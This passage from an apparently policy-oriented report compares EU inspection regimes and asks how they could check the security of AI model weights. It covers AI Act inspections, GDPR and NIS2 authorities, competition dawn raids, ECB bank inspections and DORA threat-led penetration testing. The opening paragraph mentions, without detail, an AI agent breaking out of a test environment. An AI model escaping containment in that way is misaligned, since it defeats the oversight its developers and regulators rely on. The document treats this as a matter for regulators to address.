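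The AI Office has put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the two hacking incidents, but whether it could enter their premises depends on which duties it relies on. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches in this matter. An inspection might be possible under the duties for systems, since an agent is normally a system, but none of those now in force is about an agent breaking out of a test environment. The duties for models to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity fit the events much better, but they come without a right of entry.

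### Can evidence about a chatbot be used against the model provider?

Suppose inspectors are at a company's Dublin office to check whether its image generator has adequate safeguards. They find a security review in a folder of safety documents, which records that 200 contractors can copy the weights of the company's best model. This is strong evidence of a breach of Article 55. Nothing in the new articles or the preamble expressly states whether the AI Office may use the review, so what follows is an interpretation of the text.

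The case for using information from an inspection to enforce Article 55 begins with Article 75a(8), under which such information "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". This covers the whole AI Act, including Article 55. The legislators could have limited the use to the rules on AI systems, but did not. They did restrict the exchange of information between the AI Act and the DSA, which suggests that they saw no need for a similar barrier within the AI Act. The AI Office also enforces the rules on both systems and models, and its officials cannot be expected to forget what they have read.

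On the other side, the inspectors must state the subject and purpose of the visit. They may examine material relevant to their tasks under the part of the Act on systems, and may ask questions only about the stated subject. These limits protect the company against a general search, but the stated subject would offer little protection if everything in the building could be used under any article of the Act. Article 75a(8) can also be read as an additional limit that stops the Office from passing documents to, say, the tax authorities, without widening the purpose of the inspection.

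The two rules are easiest to reconcile by separating the search from the later use of what inspectors find. Inspectors whose order concerns image safeguards may not look for evidence about the security of the weights. If they come across the review while properly searching for something else, the Office may treat it as a lead. It can then request the same document from the company under Article 91, which covers model providers, and rely on the copy the company supplies. Courts have accepted a similar solution in competition cases. Using the copy taken during the inspection would be riskier, because the company could ask the Court of Justice to exclude it.

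The AI Office could not plan on such a discovery. If it ordered an inspection of the image generator in order to examine the model's security, it would be misusing its power, and the Court could annul the decision. Proving a hidden motive is difficult, but the inspectors' questions would be good evidence of it. For example, they would have trouble explaining how a day of questions about encryption keys and visitor badges related to sexual images.

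### Data protection authorities

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives national authorities a right of entry that covers cloud companies more clearly. Article 58 lets them obtain access to the premises and equipment of both the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI company is normally the controller of its users' chat histories, and a cloud company that stores them is normally its processor. An authority investigating the security of those chats could therefore enter the cloud company's data centre in the authority's own country, subject to national procedure. The 2026 regulation leaves these powers intact.

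A GDPR inspection may be the closest thing in current EU law to an inspection of an AI company's physical security. The GDPR requires controllers and processors to protect personal data with appropriate measures, so inspectors can examine doors, access rights and encryption. If the model runs in the same hall as the stored chats, some of those measures also protect its weights.

But the authority can act only where personal data is involved. A data centre used only to train models may hold no chats, but the training data will often include names and other personal details. The weights themselves may also count as personal data if someone can extract such details from them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded in December 2024 that this has to be assessed case by case. If the weights contain nothing about identifiable people, their theft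 could be disastrous for security without breaching the GDPR.

### Cybersecurity authorities

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires each member state to supervise important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Under Article 32, authorities can subject those classed as essential to on-site inspections, random checks by trained professionals and security audits, as Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 31 — 37)* sets out. These powers could cover most of what an inspector needs to check a server hall.

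Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I* explains that the NIS2 directive applies to the types of organisation listed in its two annexes, generally if they are at least medium-sized. Developing AI models is not a listed activity, so an AI company is covered only if it also does something on the list, such as offering cloud computing or running a search engine. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA makes it more likely that OpenAI counts as a search engine provider under NIS2, but does not settle the question. Search engines are in the less strictly supervised class, which authorities inspect only after they have some indication of a breach.

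Cloud companies and data centres, by contrast, are on the list. According to the preamble of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the directive should cover even data centres that do not offer cloud services. Large companies of either kind count as essential, so authorities can inspect them without waiting for an incident. The authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment is in charge, but it may need help from another authority if the building is elsewhere. A cloud company that refuses AI officials entry to its server hall may therefore already have to admit cybersecurity inspectors.

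These inspectors check whether the cloud company manages the risks to its own services. They can find an unlocked side door or former employees who still have badges. But protecting model weights depends largely on the AI company, which decides who may read the files, where to keep the encryption keys and what triggers an alarm. A cloud company can therefore pass its inspection even if a customer lets hundreds of contractors read its model weights.

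## How does a competition dawn raid work?

The Commission has been able to inspect companies in competition cases since the 1960s. The current rules are in *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003*, which the Commission uses to enforce the EU's bans on cartels and on the abuse of a dominant market position. Article 75a of the AI Act repeats much of this regulation almost word for word, so court judgments on competition raids will probably guide the AI Office's inspections.

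### Grounds for suspicion

The EU courts require the Commission to have "sufficiently serious indicia" before it raids a company. This means information solid enough to justify a reasonable suspicion of an infringement. The Commission does not need proof, since the purpose of the raid is to find it.

In 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that a detailed and coherent complaint can justify a raid by itself, according to a comparison of recent judgments on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. The Commission had inspected the drinks company Red Bull after receiving an 80-page complaint from a competitor and asking the competitor several times for more detail. It did not have to check the allegations with anyone else first, because doing so might have warned Red Bull. Red Bull has appealed.

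The Commission can also find grounds for an inspection itself. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes how officials searched the transcripts of several hundred thousand earnings calls, in which managers talk to investors, for about 500 two-word phrases on strategy or competitors. The big tyre makers used these phrases unusually often. Officials then read the passages and suspected that the companies were signalling future prices to one another. In January 2024 the Commission ordered an inspection of Michelin.

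On 9 July 2025 the General Court accepted this method but annulled the part of the inspection decision that covered an earlier period. The same search had found no suspicious statements from that period. The Commission relied instead on what managers had later said about it, which the Court found too weak. The Commission cannot use what it seized about the earlier period, according to Rubber Journal Asia's *Michelin wins partial win against EU over raids*.

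In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled in full the decisions to inspect several French supermarket groups. White & Case's *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions* explains that the Commission had interviewed the groups' suppliers without properly recording the interviews, so it had no valid evidence to justify the inspections.

### The decision and its subject

The Commission can inspect under a written authorisation, which a company may refuse, or under a formal decision, which it must accept. The decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, its starting date, the possible penalties and the right to challenge the decision in court. The Commission must consult the national competition authority beforehand, but the company usually learns of the decision only when the inspectors hand it over.

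The decision need not disclose the Commission's evidence, and its wording can be fairly loose. Michelin objected to expressions such as "including" and "at least", but the General Court held that they did not make the decision unlawful as long as the company could understand essentially what it was suspected of.

Still, inspectors may search only for material on the stated subject. Before its first inspection of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, the Commission told its inspectors about other suspicions that the inspection decision did not cover, and they then seized documents about those suspicions. The Court of Justice held that this made the first inspection irregular and annulled the second and third inspection decisions, according to the competition law blog Chilling Competition (2015).

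The rule follows from the need for grounds. If inspectors could look for anything once inside, the Commission could use a well-founded suspicion about one practice to search for evidence of another. However, the Court confirmed that the Commission may open a new investigation when it comes across evidence of another infringement by chance.

An AI company could cite the Deutsche Bahn judgment if the AI Office used an inspection of the company's image generator to look into the security of its model weights. Regulation 1/2003 is stricter than the AI Act on the later use of documents, because Article 28 of the Regulation lets the Commission use information only for the purpose for which it was acquired.

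### Inside the building

Inspectors typically arrive early in the morning. Article 20 lets them enter premises, copy business records, seal rooms and question staff. The seals let them check whether anyone has entered a room overnight. Article 75a gives the AI Office similar powers.

Most of the work is on computers. The team includes forensic IT experts, who can search the company's systems and recover deleted files. They may also examine employees' phones, including private ones used for work. The inspectors search the data with keywords and judge whether each document they find is relevant. According to an OECD paper, they then show the selected documents to the company, which can object that a document is outside the subject of the inspection or contains confidential legal advice.

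The amount of data can be very large. At Red Bull, the Commission took five terabytes, requested another 16.6, and estimated that it would need at least six months to analyse the data. It continued the inspection at its offices in Brussels, which the General Court considered proportionate. The Commission reimbursed Red Bull for the additional costs of the move, but not for its lawyers, whom Red Bull would have needed anyway. The General Court upheld that refusal on 22 April 2026, and Red Bull has appealed against this judgment as well, EU Law Radar reports.

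If an employee gives a wrong answer to the inspectors' questions, the Commission can set a deadline for the company to correct it. Outside an inspection, the Commission can formally interview a person only with their consent.

Article 21 adds a power to inspect other premises, including the homes of managers and staff. The Commission must reasonably suspect that business records relevant to a serious infringement are kept there, and a national judge must authorise the inspection in advance. The article covers "any other premises", so it could arguably include a cloud company's data centre where the suspected company stores its records. Article 75a of the AI Act contains no such provision.

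### Judges before and after the raid

No EU court examines an inspection decision before the raid. A national judge gets involved if the company resists and national law requires a court's permission for the police to help. The judge's review is as narrow as under the AI Act and cannot cover whether the inspection is necessary.

Afterwards, the company can ask the General Court to annul the inspection decision. The law firm Luther explains that the Court will not examine the inspectors' conduct in that action, so the company must challenge it separately. A company that doesn't want a particular file copied must object on the spot and may then have to seek an urgent court order. Few companies go to court. LexBlog counts more than 40 raids since 2015 and eight court challenges in ten years.

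The Court of Justice of the European Union approved most of this system on 16 July 2026, in a judgment on the Portuguese competition authority. According to its summary of the ruling, *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), a competition authority may seize business emails without a court's prior permission if the law strictly limits the seizure and a court can fully review it later. But if people use a phone or computer for both work and private life, a court or an independent administrative body must review access to its data beforehand.

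The case concerned a national authority, but the ruling relies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds the Commission. Regulation 1/2003 does not provide for such review when inspectors examine phones at business premises. The Commission may therefore have to find an independent body to approve these searches, or expect companies to challenge them.

### Fines for obstruction

Under Article 23, the Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for refusing an inspection, producing incomplete records, giving misleading answers or breaking a seal. Under Article 24, it can also impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to submit.

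In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON 38 million euros for a broken seal. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) 15.9 million euros because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024), the employee deleted them after learning of the inspection, and the inspectors discovered that messages were missing when they examined the phone. IFF admitted the deletion immediately and helped to restore the messages, so the Commission halved the fine from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent of turnover. E.ON's fine was 0.14 per cent of turnover, so both fines were far below the maximum.

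A company that takes part in a cartel can be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover, so one with serious wrongdoing to hide may prefer the smaller fine for withholding evidence. In the Red Bull case, the General Court treated this gap as a reason that a written request for information might not be enough. The argument is weaker for AI models, because the maximum fine for withholding evidence is the same as for the wrongdoing itself. But even a high fine deters a company from withholding evidence only if it thinks the Commission might discover that something is missing.

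### The same model in newer laws

Three newer laws give the Commission similar powers. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, repeats the Article 20 list with few changes (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*). The DSA and the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which deals with money from governments outside the EU, also allow inspections. In December 2025 the Commission used the Foreign Subsidies Regulation to inspect the Dublin offices of the Chinese-owned online retailer Temu without warning. This was the second raid under that regulation, after one at the Chinese company Nuctech in 2024, according to Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement*. *Temu accused of obstructing EU inspection in Ireland* (Camba, 2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Temu had failed to hand over information during the inspection.

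### What surprise achieves

Surprise lets inspectors secure records before anyone can hide or destroy them. Michelin argued that the Commission could have sent it written questions, since the suspicious statements were public. The General Court disagreed because the internal drafts and discussions behind those statements were not public, and the company might have altered or destroyed them if it had known of the investigation. The IFF employee deleted messages even with inspectors already at the company, and two weeks' notice would have allowed time to replace the phone as well.

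A raid could be just as useful for checking a security claim. Suppose an AI company claims, as in the earlier example, that only thirty people can enter its server hall, and adds that an alarm sounds whenever someone copies the weights. Inspectors who arrive unannounced might find ninety names in the badge system and an email from an engineer warning that the alarm has been off since the spring. Neither record would be likely to appear in a report the company wrote for a regulator.

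Competition inspectors do not test defences. Article 20 lets them read records and question people, which suits a cartel investigation because much of the evidence is in what people wrote to each other. Security also depends on how defences would perform in an attack. An inspector can establish that the company installed an alarm and that its log shows no gaps, but not that the alarm would catch a skilled intruder. The Commission could bring security engineers as accompanying experts, who would understand the records better, but the article does not authorise them to carry out attacks.

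The need for prior grounds also limits raids. An employee's detailed account of shared passwords would probably justify one, and an unexplained leak might, but a general belief that AI laboratories are attractive targets would not. A company with poor monitoring may show no outward sign of trouble because it hasn't noticed the intruders, so raids based on suspicion could miss some of the worst cases.

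Copying data on the scale of the Red Bull case could create a new security risk. The 21.6 terabytes that the Commission took or requested would hold ten copies of a model with a trillion weights. Inspectors who copied whole drives from an AI company might take the weights to Brussels, where they could also be stolen. They would do better to copy the access logs and settings and leave the weights where they are.

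### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

The current rules tie an inspection to a building, although the company's data may be in the cloud and its staff at home. In a consultation that began in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed two main changes to inspections. The first is a power to order a company to preserve digital and physical information. The second would make fully remote inspections possible by separating inspections from the power to enter premises and extending them to all business records, wherever the company stores them. Another option would let the Commission summon people to compulsory interviews.

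According to McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids*, some of the 73 respondents considered preservation orders less intrusive than a raid, while others questioned the need for them because case law already obliges companies to preserve evidence. For remote inspections, respondents wanted at least the same safeguards as in a traditional raid, including a formal decision, a defined scope and the presence of lawyers.

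The Commission now seems less interested in fully remote inspections. Mayer Brown's *A new dawn for dawn raids* (2026), which summarises a 1 June conference with a Commission official on the panel, reports that competition lawyers see a big difference between the Commission searching a copied set of data and searching a company's live systems. The Commission appears to prefer the copied set. In *What's Happening in Competition Dawn Raids Across Europe* (2026), the same firm expects "remote" inspection to mean reviewing data that inspectors have secured at the premises or through a preservation order. It also expects orders like those already available under the DMA and the DSA.

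In December 2025 the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the expected date had slipped to the first half of 2027, and the Commission had apparently not published anything by early December. After publication, the Parliament and the national governments would have to negotiate the text, so the new powers are unlikely to apply before 2028.

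For security checks, preservation orders might be the more valuable of the two changes. Companies often overwrite detailed access logs after a few weeks or months to save space, and an order could preserve them until an expert could read them. The order would have to name particular logs, since Mayer Brown warns that an order to keep everything could paralyse a company with complex systems. Remote inspection of copied data would be less useful, because a copy shows how a system was set up on the day of copying, and a security expert would also want to see the live system. The revision concerns competition law, so the AI Office could not use the new powers to check a model provider unless legislators also amended the AI Act.

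## How does the European Central Bank inspect a bank on site?

The European Central Bank (ECB) can send inspectors into a bank without suspecting it of anything. Since November 2014 it has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, working with the national authorities, and inspections are a routine part of this work. The ECB can therefore inspect a bank that has poor security but no visible incident, whereas a competition authority would probably lack grounds to raid it.

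### The power to enter

The ECB's investigatory powers are in Articles 10 to 13 of Regulation 1024/2013. Article 10 lets the ECB demand any information it needs to supervise banks, including regular reports in a set format, and a bank cannot refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. Article 11 lets officials examine and copy records and obtain explanations from staff, but they may interview outsiders only if those people consent.

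Article 12 adds the right to enter business premises. The ECB must tell the national authority beforehand, but it may arrive without warning the bank if "the proper conduct and efficiency of the inspection so require". If the bank resists, the national authority must help the ECB, including by sealing rooms and records where necessary.

The ECB needs a formal decision for each inspection. Under Better Regulation's *Article 143 ECB decision to conduct an on-site inspection* (2014), the decision must give the inspection's subject and purpose and state that obstructing the inspectors is a breach of an ECB decision. It does not have to name a suspected infringement, whereas a company facing a dawn raid must be able to tell what the Commission suspects.

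Article 13 gives national judges the same narrow review as the competition rules and the AI Act. They can ask why the ECB suspects an infringement, but in a routine inspection it may not suspect one. It would then presumably explain why it chose the bank and the subject, and the judge would decide whether force was excessive for that purpose.

De Bellis (2021), in *Multi-level administration, inspections and fundamental rights*, argues that the remedies available after inspections by EU bodies, including the ECB, do not meet all the criteria of the European Court of Human Rights. This gap matters more when no judge has reviewed the inspection beforehand.

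The ECB can also inspect firms to which a bank has outsourced work. If a bank runs its payment system in a cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, the ECB can inspect the cloud company there, whereas the AI Office's right to make such a visit is doubtful. But the ECB may inspect only for banking supervision, so it could not use the visit to check how the cloud company protects an AI developer's model weights. Outside the EU, it also needs the consent of the local authorities.

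### An IT inspection from start to finish

The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) describes the procedure in eight steps, from the notification letter to the bank's action plan. In June 2026 the ECB said it expected to publish a revised version by the end of the year.

Suppose the ECB wants to know who can open a bank's customer database and whether the bank would notice a theft. The bank's Joint Supervisory Team, a group of ECB and national supervisors permanently assigned to it, would often propose the inspection. The ECB plans its inspections at least once a year and gives each bank a rough timetable. It then appoints a head of mission to lead the inspection. Members of the Joint Supervisory Team may take part but may not lead, which brings in an outside view of the bank.

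The head of mission and the standing team's coordinator agree on a memo setting out the reasons, scope and objectives. The bank normally receives a letter a few weeks, and at least five working days, before the inspection. The ECB reserves unannounced inspections for events or incidents that require immediate action.

The inspectors then make their first request for information, asking for an organisation chart and the written procedures on the subject. In this case they would probably also ask for a list of everyone with administrator rights and the alarm records from the past few months. They also ask for a lockable room near the area they are inspecting. At the opening meeting at the bank, the head of mission explains the plan to the board member responsible for IT.

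During the fieldwork, the inspectors compare the bank's documents with what its staff and systems do. At least two inspectors attend each important interview. The inspectors may speak to any employee without the bank's contact person in the room. In a "walk-through", they follow one case through a whole process. For example, they might pick an employee who left in March and check when the personnel department reported the departure, when the IT department received the message and whether the employee's account still works.

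Inspectors also take samples, and may extrapolate from them if they show the bank how they did it. For example, if 4 of 50 sampled former employees still have working accounts, and 2,000 people left during the year, the best estimate is 160 such accounts. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 385.

The inspectors have read-only access to the bank's systems and may not accept any rights that would let them change data. This prevents accidents in systems that handle people's money. It also means they can find an active user account that the bank should have closed, but cannot use it to steal a file and see whether anyone reacts.

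The head of mission then drafts a report, which a separate ECB division and the national authority check for consistency with other inspections. The bank discusses the draft with the inspectors at an exit meeting and has two weeks to comment in writing. The final report includes the bank's comments and the head of mission's answers. Each finding has a grade from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact), based on its actual or potential effect on areas such as the bank's finances, governance and risk control. For example, the 160 accounts might be an F3 if they give access to the customer database, but an F1 if they give access only to data that isn't sensitive.

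After the report, the standing team takes over again. Most inspections end in a letter of recommendations, which is not legally binding. For more serious problems, the ECB can adopt a binding decision after giving the bank a hearing period, usually two weeks. The bank then submits an action plan, and the standing team monitors the work until it is finished. Here, the bank would have to show that it had closed the old accounts and that it now removes people's access on time when they leave.

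### Who inspects, and for how long?

National authorities supply most of the inspectors, according to *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026). A team can mix ECB staff with supervisors from several countries. It can also include outside consultants, who must sign confidentiality agreements.

The inspectors typically spend 4 to 16 weeks at the bank. From the opening meeting to the final report, an inspection took 33 weeks on average in 2025 and takes 29 weeks in 2026. The bank may hear of serious problems well before the final report, because inspectors can discuss preliminary findings with it. The ECB wants to shorten the process further in 2027, partly through smaller inspections on narrower subjects.

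### What inspectors found in 2025

In its annual supervisory report, the ECB (2026) counts 163 on-site inspections launched in 2025. Of these, 22 were about IT risk and 8 about operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep working through a disruption. These two categories made up 18 per cent of the total, up from 13 per cent in 2024. The ECB does not count cybersecurity inspections separately, but says its IT inspections in 2025 focused on cybersecurity and risks from technology suppliers.

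The 22 IT inspections each took place at a different bank. The ECB directly supervised 113 banks in mid-2024, so at this rate a bank would have an IT inspection about once every five years. The ECB chooses banks partly by risk, so it will inspect some more often than others. Between inspections, the ECB has to rely on the bank's reports and its standing team.

The largest share of severe IT findings concerned the management of IT and cybersecurity, particularly how banks protect data and detect attacks. Inspectors also found considerable deficiencies in how banks manage outsourced IT. Some banks had not properly identified their IT risks, or their boards had not supervised them well enough. In its 2025 review of the banks, the ECB (2025) reports using binding measures to deal with, among other things, severe weaknesses found during on-site inspections.

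The annual report does not give the number of severe findings or the share of inspected banks that had them. The results show which problems recur, but not how common they are across banks. Even a full count would probably overstate their frequency, because inspectors focus on banks and subjects where they expect higher risks or weaker controls.

### The 2024 cyber resilience stress test

In January 2024 the ECB began testing how banks would recover from a successful cyberattack. In the scenario, all preventive measures had failed and the attack had severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems. According to the results the ECB published that July (ECB, 2024), 109 banks took part, and all of them answered a questionnaire and submitted documents.

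The ECB chose 28 of these banks, from different countries and of different types, for a more demanding version. They had to carry out an actual IT recovery test and provide evidence that it had worked, and supervisors visited them on site.

The ECB concluded that banks had plans for responding to and recovering from a cyberattack but needed to improve them. Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024) lists business continuity after an attack, backups and the scrutiny of external providers among the weak points. It also notes that the ECB named no banks and published very few details. Each bank received its own feedback, and some had already corrected problems by the time the test ended. The ECB used the results in its annual assessment of each bank, but they did not affect its guidance on how much capital the bank should hold.

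The scenario assumed the attackers had already succeeded, so the test could not show how hard it was to break in. The test also dealt with damage to data, which a bank can repair from a good backup, but a backup cannot undo the theft of model weights.

The ECB followed up on the weaknesses in 2025 but did not repeat the exercise. Its main stress test that year measured whether banks had enough capital to survive a recession. The 2026 test is meant to identify which geopolitical events could severely damage each bank's finances. In 2025 the ECB also began to oversee threat-led penetration testing of banks, in which testers attack live systems.

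### Would documents have shown the same?

Inspectors found serious weaknesses at banks that already report to the ECB throughout the year. This does not prove that a supervisor reviewing documents would have missed them, because the ECB publishes its findings by subject and does not explain how inspectors discovered each one. A supervisor could notice from documents that a bank has no risk assessment for its cloud contract, or that the board's minutes never mention cybersecurity. It is harder to discover from documents that nobody has switched on an alarm the bank's policy requires, although an old test report might mention it.

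According to the annual report, almost 63 per cent of the measures that the ECB asked banks to take in 2025 came from on-site inspections and investigations of banks' internal models, which banks use to calculate how much capital they need. This figure is weaker evidence for on-site work than it looks. Banks themselves requested more than 90 per cent of the model investigations, usually to get approval for a change. Inspectors also read many documents and spend weeks on one subject, so they would probably find more than a desk supervisor even if they worked from their own office.

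A better test would compare what a bank claimed in its documents with what inspectors later found on the same point. The cyber stress test came close, because 28 banks both filled in the questionnaire and tried to restore their systems. The ECB could have reported how many of them missed the recovery time they had promised, but it published no such comparison. Even that comparison would have shown the value of the recovery test more than the value of the visit.

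The remaining evidence is the judgement of experienced supervisors. According to the ECB's guide, one purpose of inspections is to check that the information banks report is accurate, and the ECB evidently thought a questionnaire was not enough for the 28 banks. This deserves some weight, although the ECB is describing its own method. Comparing documents with one another can also miss errors that they share.

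In the example of the former employees, the policy and the list of departures might both be in order even though the former employees' accounts still work. An inspector would find this by looking at the live system, and might be able to do that from Frankfurt with a suitable login. Being in the building matters more for checking physical security and for talking to staff who would not put their doubts in an email. The findings on banks therefore support checking systems directly, but they are weaker evidence that the inspector must always be in the building.

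Inspection findings, like paperwork, can also go out of date. The questions and answers in the ECB's *Public consultation on a draft guide to on-site inspections* describe an inspection as taking place at a specific point in time. For example, a bank that closes every old account in May may have another hundred by the following spring.

### Why the method suits banks

Mercier and colleagues, who work at the ECB, write that inspections have made European banks more resilient. That is plausible but hard to prove because, as the ECB acknowledges, the effects of supervision may come late or not appear in any data, and apparent effects may have other causes. Several features of banking supervision still make banks likely to take an inspector's findings seriously.

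A bank needs a licence to operate, and the ECB can withdraw it in cases set out in law. It would be unlikely to do so over 160 forgotten accounts, but Article 16 of Regulation 1024/2013 gives it many milder powers. It can require a bank to strengthen its controls, hold more capital or restrict its business, and it can remove unsuitable board members. It can use most of these powers without waiting for a breach, if the bank's arrangements do not ensure sound risk management or if the bank is likely to break the rules within the next 12 months.

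This gives a bank some reason to follow the recommendations even in a non-binding letter, because it knows what may happen if it ignores them. If a bank misses a binding deadline, the ECB can impose penalty payments that grow each day. In 2025 it set the total penalty for one bank that had not complied with a decision on climate-related and environmental risks.

An AI provider does not need a comparable licence to develop a model or put it on the EU market. The Commission also cannot order a provider to improve its security as readily as the ECB can order a bank to strengthen its controls.

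The standing team is just as important because it knows the bank before the inspectors arrive and can direct them to the right subject. It also remains afterwards, so it can check whether the bank does what it promised. A one-off team of experts might find the same weakness, but someone else would have to check six months later whether the company had corrected it.

Inspections on this scale also need many people. Even with only five people per team, the 163 inspections of 2025 would have filled 815 team places. If each inspector took part in three inspections a year, the ECB would need about 270 inspectors, nearly twice the AI Office's entire reported staff of 140. The AI Office would have far fewer companies to inspect, though. Inspecting 5 to 15 providers once a year with teams of the same size would fill only 25 to 75 places. Finding people who understand both data-centre security and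 AI models would probably be harder than paying for them.

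## What does threat-led testing under DORA prove?

In threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), skilled testers attack a financial firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks, using the methods of real attackers, while almost nobody at the firm knows that it is a test. They can try to steal a file to see whether anyone notices, which ECB inspectors may not do. Articles 26 and 27 of DORA make these tests compulsory for the most important financial firms in the EU.

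### Which firms, and how often?

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. These are functions whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or services, such as payments at a large bank. Ordinary methods, such as vulnerability scans and physical security reviews, are enough for the yearly tests. A smaller group of firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years, though the supervisor can ask for it more or less often depending on a firm's risks.

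*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines this smaller group. It includes systemically important banks, the leading trading venues, the largest insurers and the institutions that settle trades in shares and bonds. It also includes payment companies that handled more than 150 billion euros of payments in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test, and can add other types of firms, such as crypto companies.

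The detailed rules are based on TIBER-EU, a framework for test attacks that the ECB published in 2018 and updated in January 2025. DORA and the delegated regulation contain the binding requirements, and TIBER-EU is a non-binding handbook for meeting them. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), TIBER-EU is meant for important firms whose IT is already fairly mature. A firm with very weak IT would learn little from an elaborate attack that it could not learn from a cheap scan.

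### Why attack live systems?

Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) is meant to show how a firm's people, procedures and technology cope together with a targeted attack, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation. TLPT therefore targets live systems. Attacking a copy would be safer, but a copy has no staff monitoring it overnight and no helpdesk that an intruder could deceive.

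A threat-led test could crash a payment system, or destroy or leak customer data. The firm therefore has to assess the risks beforehand, and the testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function or attack systems outside the agreed scope. If something goes wrong, the employee in charge of the test can suspend it.

### From notification to repair plan

When the ECB notifies a bank that it must carry out a test, the bank appoints a test leader and has three months to send the ECB a project plan and a code name. A small "control team" within the bank then manages the test. Normally, only this team, the board, the testers, the firm that supplies threat intelligence and the ECB may know about it. The staff who defend the bank's systems, known as the blue team, must not know, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

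Within six months of the notification, the bank submits a document on the scope of the test. The document lists all the bank's critical functions, explains which ones are left out of the test and why, and proposes "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach. One flag might be a particular record in the customer database. Both the bank's board and the authority must approve the document.

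An outside company then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what attackers could find out about it. The company proposes several scenarios, and the leader of the control team selects at least three. These must include an interruption of service, tampering with data and a theft of confidential information. One scenario may involve a threat that does not exist yet.

The testers, or red team, turn the scenarios into a plan, which the control team and the authority approve. The attack must last at least 12 weeks, and the testers report their progress weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that they can test the remaining defences. If an employee detects the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and the blue team can continue the test together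 openly.

After the attack, the bank tells the blue team what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team then writes its own report on what it noticed, and both teams replay the attack step by step, all within ten weeks of the end of the attack. They also work together on weaknesses the testers found and on matters they could not test. Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each problem, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

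A bank that uses all the time allowed and runs the shortest possible attack needs about 14 months for the process, plus the time the authority takes for its approvals.

### What the authority does

The authority decides which firms to test and appoints a test manager for each test. The test manager approves the scope, the intelligence report and the plan of attack, follows the weekly reports and can stop a bank from hiring unsuitable testers. The bank hires and pays the testers who carry out the attack, manages the risks and repairs the weaknesses they find.

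The ECB is the authority for the large banks it supervises, although it can assign the work to a national team. These banks must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must hire external testers for every third test. An external team normally needs a manager with at least five years of experience and two more testers with at least two years each.

Under this arrangement, the authority does not have to employ its own attackers, but the bank chooses and pays the people who test it. A team that hopes to be hired again may be tempted to go easy on the bank. The authority reduces this risk by approving the plan and being present throughout the test. Requiring a bank to change testers would reduce it further, and the British authorities already encourage firms to do so, though mainly to vary the methods used.

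The delegated regulation encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same bank while a test is running, so that the bank can treat the test as an opportunity to learn. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), however, the bank's standing supervisory team assesses the results and the repair plan.

At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other countries can accept it. The attestation must give the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents that the authority examined, but it need not mention any result. A bank whose testers copied the entire customer database can receive the same attestation as a bank whose testers achieved nothing. The ECB can refuse to issue one if the test broke the rules, for example because the blue team knew about it.

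### What British tests have found

CBEST, a comparable British programme that began in 2014, publishes its common findings every year. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial infrastructure. The scenarios most often involved state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders.

Many of the weaknesses the testers exploited were nevertheless basic. Firms left security updates uninstalled, stored passwords in readable form, gave staff more access than they needed or did not separate important systems from the rest of the network. Testers could deceive some employees and helpdesks. Some firms also had poorly adjusted alarms and were bad at noticing when data left the network, which would be particularly serious in a company that holds model weights.

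The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics in the 2025 assessments, or about 36 per assessment. It does not report how many attempts failed, how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, or how many teams reached their objectives. The findings are good evidence that these kinds of problem exist at large financial firms, but they give little indication of how common the problems are.

The firms also assessed their own ability to collect and use information about attackers, and their scores exceeded the targets in every area. These scores do not contradict the test results, because a firm can know about attackers without being able to stop them. But a regulator who had seen only the self-assessments would probably have overestimated the firms' security.

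In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, the consultant Carl Hunt notes that many of these problems have persisted for years, and calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments". Firms may be failing to repair what testers find, or testers may be finding the same problems at different firms each year. The Bank does not name the firms, so readers cannot tell from its summaries which explanation is right.

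### Progress under DORA by late 2026

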